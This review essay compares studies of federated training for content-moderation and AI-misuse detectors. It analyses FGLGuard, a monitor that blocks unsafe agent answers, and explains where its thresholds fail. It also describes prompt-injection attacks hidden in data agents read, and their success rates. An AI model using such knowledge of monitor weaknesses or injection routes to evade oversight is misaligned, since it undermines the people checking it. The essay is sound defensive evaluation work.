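In *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation*, Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2022) started from about 86,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled abusive, hateful or normal. They merged "abusive" and "hateful" into "harmful" and gave 1,000 tweets to each of 50 simulated users, who all took part in each of 20 rounds of training a small neural network. When half of each user's tweets were harmful, the federated classifier had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for one trained on 50,000 pooled tweets.

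The classifier lost those ten points under easy conditions, where every user had the same number of tweets and the same share of harmful ones. When only 10% of each user's tweets were harmful, the gap grew to 16 points (0.74 against 0.90). On four other collections of tweets, covering sarcasm, racism and sexism, offensive language, and cyberbullying, the gap ranged from 9 to 18 points.

A different decision threshold might close part of the gap. In the test set, 8% of tweets were harmful. The classifier trained on data with 10% harmful tweets caught half of the harmful tweets with 82% precision, while the one trained on data with 50% caught 77% with 40% precision. These figures give balanced accuracies of about 0.745 and 0.835, almost exactly the reported AUCs, so Leonidou and colleagues seem to have calculated AUC from yes/no decisions at one threshold instead of from scores. If so, the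 federated classifier may rank tweets better than its AUC suggests.

Longer training may help too. AUC was 0.81 with 50 users and 20 rounds, and 0.85 with 628 users and 100 rounds, with 100 tweets per user in both cases. In each round of the longer run, the server picked users at random, so every user was equally likely to be left out. User-level privacy noise lowered AUC to about 0.80 with *ε* = 5 and 0.75 with *ε* = 3. The study did not include a classifier trained by one user alone, so it does not measure how much a user gained by joining.

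### Participants with different kinds of data

In *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification*, Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2024) treated four public datasets of English posts as four organisations. The datasets' annotators had followed different guidelines, and the share of offensive posts in the training data ranged from 33% to 83%. The researchers converted all the labels to "offensive" or "not offensive", trained a language model on each dataset and averaged the finished models once. In some versions, they then trained the averaged model further on a fifth of one dataset.

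Each organisation's own model did best on its own test posts, beating even the highest-scoring averaged model on those posts by 0.010 to 0.028 in macro-F1. According to the paper's abstract, averaging beat the baselines on every dataset, but the results support this for only one baseline, which took the most confident answer from four separate models.

Averaging models was more useful on other organisations' posts. A model trained only on the AHSD dataset scored 0.699 on posts from another dataset, OLID. The average of the AHSD and OLID models, trained further on AHSD, scored 0.830. This supports the idea of a lab running its own classifier, which would be best on familiar traffic, alongside a shared one that could recognise misuse that had so far appeared only elsewhere. Repeated rounds of averaging might do better than the single average tested here.

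Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) simulated four participants in *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, each with a different combination of language and target group. For example, one had hate speech against Black people in Afrikaans, and another had hate speech against war victims in Russian. With nine training sentences each, training together rather than alone raised F1 for all four participants by 0.01 to 0.06 across two language models. With 15 sentences each, it raised the larger model's F1 by 0.02 to 0.15 but lowered the smaller model's for three of the four participants, by up to 0.11. The paper describes the gains as consistent, but these figures do not support that.

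The same study tested a shared encoder with a private final layer, the design that should help labs whose labels conflict. Compared with ordinary federated training, this design lowered F1 by an average of 0.05 for the larger model and 0.03 for the smaller one. The result may not apply to labs, because a participant with 15 sentences can hardly train its own final layer, while a lab would have many thousands of examples.

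Neither study includes a classifier trained on pooled data. Nor does Bin Zia and colleagues' study of FedMod, which found that Mastodon servers did better working together than alone.

### A perfect score on 102 prompts

*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) studies a problem closer to the one a lab faces. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Jayathilaka divided 407 training prompts among three participants, who trained a logistic regression on fixed text embeddings over ten rounds of FedAvg. One participant's prompts were 90% benign and another's were 90% malicious. The paper describes the third participant's prompts as balanced in one place and 90% malicious in another.

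The federated classifier and the pooled one both labelled all 102 test prompts correctly, so the test cannot show whether either is better. A classifier trained by one participant alone might have passed it too. The test was also too small to estimate the false positive rate precisely. Even with no errors on 51 benign prompts, the true rate could be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or nearly 60,000 false flags in a million benign conversations. Jayathilaka acknowledges that the perfect scores reflect a small, controlled dataset.

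*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports 98% accuracy in detecting harmful content with federated training. That figure comes from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of computer network traffic made for detecting intrusions, so it is not evidence about misuse in conversations.

### FGLGuard: four operators of AI agents

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, published in September 2026, compares federated training with both alternatives. Its system, FGLGuard, monitors teams of AI agents that carry out tasks by sending one another messages. Four simulated operators each hold their own labelled "episodes", an episode being one task from start to finish. The system works as follows:

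1. A fixed language model turns each message into a list of 384 numbers.
2. A small graph neural network, with about 500,000 parameters, combines what each agent wrote in the last three rounds of messages with what its neighbours wrote. It gives every agent a risk score.
3. In each of 40 training rounds, every operator makes two passes over its own episodes, using FedProx's proximal term. The server then averages the models. If the operators' data come from different domains, each domain has the same total weight.
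4. The operators send the server the scores and labels of some held-out episodes. The server chooses the threshold that catches the most unsafe episodes while flagging at most 10% of benign ones.
5. In use, FGLGuard blocks an answer if the agent giving it, or any agent that sends messages to that agent, scores at or above the threshold. The agent may rewrite a blocked answer once.

Rival labs might object to the fourth step, because the labels reveal to the server what share of each operator's held-out episodes was unsafe. Each lab could avoid disclosing this share by setting its own threshold.

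The three main benchmarks differ in how they were labelled. A judge model labelled the 2,000 episodes from Agent-SafetyBench, and people labelled the 568 from R-Judge. For the 239 from AgentDojo, programs checked whether attacks had succeeded. The table shows AUC, which the paper calls AUROC.

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator alone | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
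| Pooled | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| FedAvg | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.689 | 0.854 | 0.662 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

FGLGuard's AUC was 0.060 to 0.133 higher than that of classifiers each operator trained alone, which is good evidence that small operators can gain from joining. FGLGuard also beat training on pooled data, but each operator had a random share of the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that federated training works well when operators' data differ. On AgentDojo, its lead over pooling was only 0.004. That test used 47 episodes, about 18 of them unsafe, which gives a single AUC a standard error of about 0.08, so the lead is too small to separate the two methods.

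*Med-MMFL* (2026), a medical benchmark, also found that federated training beat pooling in some settings, although most differences were below 1.5% and pooling led by nearly 7% on one set of chest X-rays. It suggests that differences between participants' data may be responsible, but that cannot explain FGLGuard's result, because its data was split at random. A more likely reason is that a model trained for 80 passes over a few hundred episodes learns some of their chance patterns, and averaging four such models partly cancels these out.

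The labels were less certain than the scores suggest. When GPT-5 relabelled samples of Agent-SafetyBench episodes, its agreement with the original judge was only 0.38 to 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two labs that each used a different one of these judges would therefore have many conflicting labels, but all of FGLGuard's operators used the same judge.

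They also all built their agents on the same language model, gpt-5-nano. In a repeat of the Agent-SafetyBench test with Qwen3-8B, FGLGuard's AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.637 and the pooled detector's fell from 0.695 to 0.580. Neither run combined data from different models, as a collaboration between rival labs would.

### Operators in different domains

A further test gave eight operators different kinds of data, with two operators for each of four domains. The domains were the three benchmarks above and a set of attacks hidden in tool output. On the tool attacks, federated and pooled training both produced classifiers with an AUC of 0.998. The table shows the results for the other three domains.

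| Domain | Federated, equal weight per domain | Federated, weighted by size | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.704 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.798 |
| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.519 | 0.619 |

With equal weights, federated training scored within 0.03 of pooled training in every domain. This is better evidence for a federation of labs than the main results, because the operators' data really differed. Detectors trained on a single domain averaged only 0.537 to 0.573 on the others, so an operator could not rely on a detector from an operator in another domain.

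The comparison of weighting rules is harder to interpret. The FGLGuard paper attributes the poor results of size weighting to large domains dominating small ones. But it measures size by the number of agents in the training episodes, and reports that every domain supplied exactly 1,000 of them. Both rules should therefore have given the same weights. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so the results do not show how labs should choose their weights.

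The test also doesn't show how much an operator gained on its own domain. The closest available figures come from the main experiment, where operators training alone scored 0.666, 0.762 and 0.584. These are close to the federated results of 0.673, 0.797 and 0.589, though the operators in the main experiment had more episodes each. An operator that cared only about its existing traffic may have gained little, much as Zampieri and colleagues found with offensive posts.

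### When each operator has only one label

The researchers also made the operators' labels increasingly uneven on Agent-SafetyBench, until two of the four had only benign episodes and the other two had only unsafe ones. In that extreme case, AUC fell to 0.522 with FedAvg, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and to 0.578 with FGLGuard, which uses the proximal term. Operators training alone scored 0.509, while pooled training stayed between 0.69 and 0.71. The paper concludes that the proximal term recovers most of pooling's resistance to uneven labels, but in this case it recovered less than half, since FGLGuard was 0.078 above chance and pooled training was about 0.2 above.

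An operator with only benign episodes can reduce its loss by lowering every score, and one with only unsafe episodes can do so by raising every score. After two passes over the data, their models have moved far in opposite directions, and the averaged model retains little of what separates safe episodes from unsafe ones. The collapse therefore comes from long local training on uneven labels, and averaging the models after every step would avoid it.

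Every lab will have both "yes" and "no" labels overall, but many will have only one kind for a particular category. For example, a lab that has checked its traffic for romance scams and found none has only "no" labels for that category. Labs could add synthetic scams, much as Chehbouni and colleagues gave every participant public examples of grooming.

SCAFFOLD, which is designed to correct client drift, performed inconsistently. Its AUC fell to 0.540 at a milder skew, in which 60% of each operator's episodes had the same label, although it had roughly matched FedAvg when episodes were divided randomly among operators.

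The detector also performed poorly when misuse was rare. Between 38% and 53% of the benchmark episodes were unsafe, far more than in ordinary traffic. In a test that reduced this share to 5%, with 80% of each operator's episodes having the same label, the detector caught 22.1% of unsafe episodes at a false positive rate of 10%. In a million episodes, that would mean about 11,000 correct flags and 95,000 false ones. Giving each unsafe episode up to 19 times the weight of a benign one reduced the share caught to 0.9%.

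### Live attacks and thresholds that failed

FGLGuard did better in a live test on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40.1% to 23.0%, while a detector trained on pooled data reduced it to 26.2%. The 95% confidence interval for FGLGuard is 18% to 28%, so the two may be equally good at stopping attacks.

The agents also completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks with FGLGuard, compared with 57.5% with no guard. FGLGuard can only block answers or ask for a rewrite, and it isn't obvious how that would make agents more capable, so much of the increase may be chance. If so, the pooled detector's 50.0% is uncertain too. The live test used one random seed, while the AUC figures used five.

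Poorly set thresholds caused the clearest failures. When the four operators each trained a detector alone, attacks succeeded between 15.9% and 39.8% of the time, because some thresholds were so high that the detector hardly ever blocked an answer and others so low that it blocked answers indiscriminately. A detector trained on other domains ended up with a threshold of 1.0 and never blocked anything.

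A shortage of benign examples may explain the operators' difficulty. If the researchers divided AgentDojo's 192 training episodes as they did those of Agent-SafetyBench, each operator had about five episodes for setting its threshold, of which about three were benign. A 10% budget allows no false positives among three episodes, so the threshold depended on the highest-scoring benign episode. The four operators together had about 12 benign episodes, enough to allow one false positive. By Berlin's rule, a 10% budget with a relative error of 25% requires 640 benign episodes. Some of FGLGuard's advantage over separate operators may therefore come from sharing examples for the threshold, which labs with millions of benign conversations do not need to do.

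### Absence and disagreement

All of FGLGuard's operators took part in all 40 rounds, so its results don't show what happens when a lab misses some. They also don't show what happens when labs disagree about labels. A single judge labelled the main benchmark. The four-domain test combined labels from a model, people and programs, but each method labelled different episodes, so the effect of different labelling rules can't be separated from the effect of different traffic.

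Among the other studies, only two let participants miss rounds. In both, the server randomly selected who took part in each round, so neither tested what happens when some participants attend less often than others or withdraw during incidents. Participants had different standards for what counts as harmful only in FedMod and the study by Zampieri and colleagues. Breitholtz and colleagues note that researchers rarely study participants with different label sets, and every experiment here trained on a single pair of labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". None of the experiments followed a federation after a member had left.

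FGLGuard would be a convenient starting point for filling these gaps because its code and data are public and a federated run takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor. Researchers could use the original judge to label episodes from two operators and GPT-5 to label those from the other two, then have one operator miss half the rounds. Comparing thresholds before and after these changes would show how far the scores had moved, which AUC alone does not measure.

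| Study | Compared with pooling | Compared with training alone | Different traffic or base rates | Missed rounds | Different label sets | Conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonidou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Random, in some runs | No | No |
| Zampieri and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Converted to one pair of labels | Yes, from different guidelines |
| Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
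| Bin Zia and colleagues (FedMod) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, different cut-offs and reversed labels |
| Chehbouni and colleagues (grooming) | Yes | No | Yes | Random | No | No |
| Jayathilaka | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| FGLGuard | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside the main results | No | No | Not separately from traffic |
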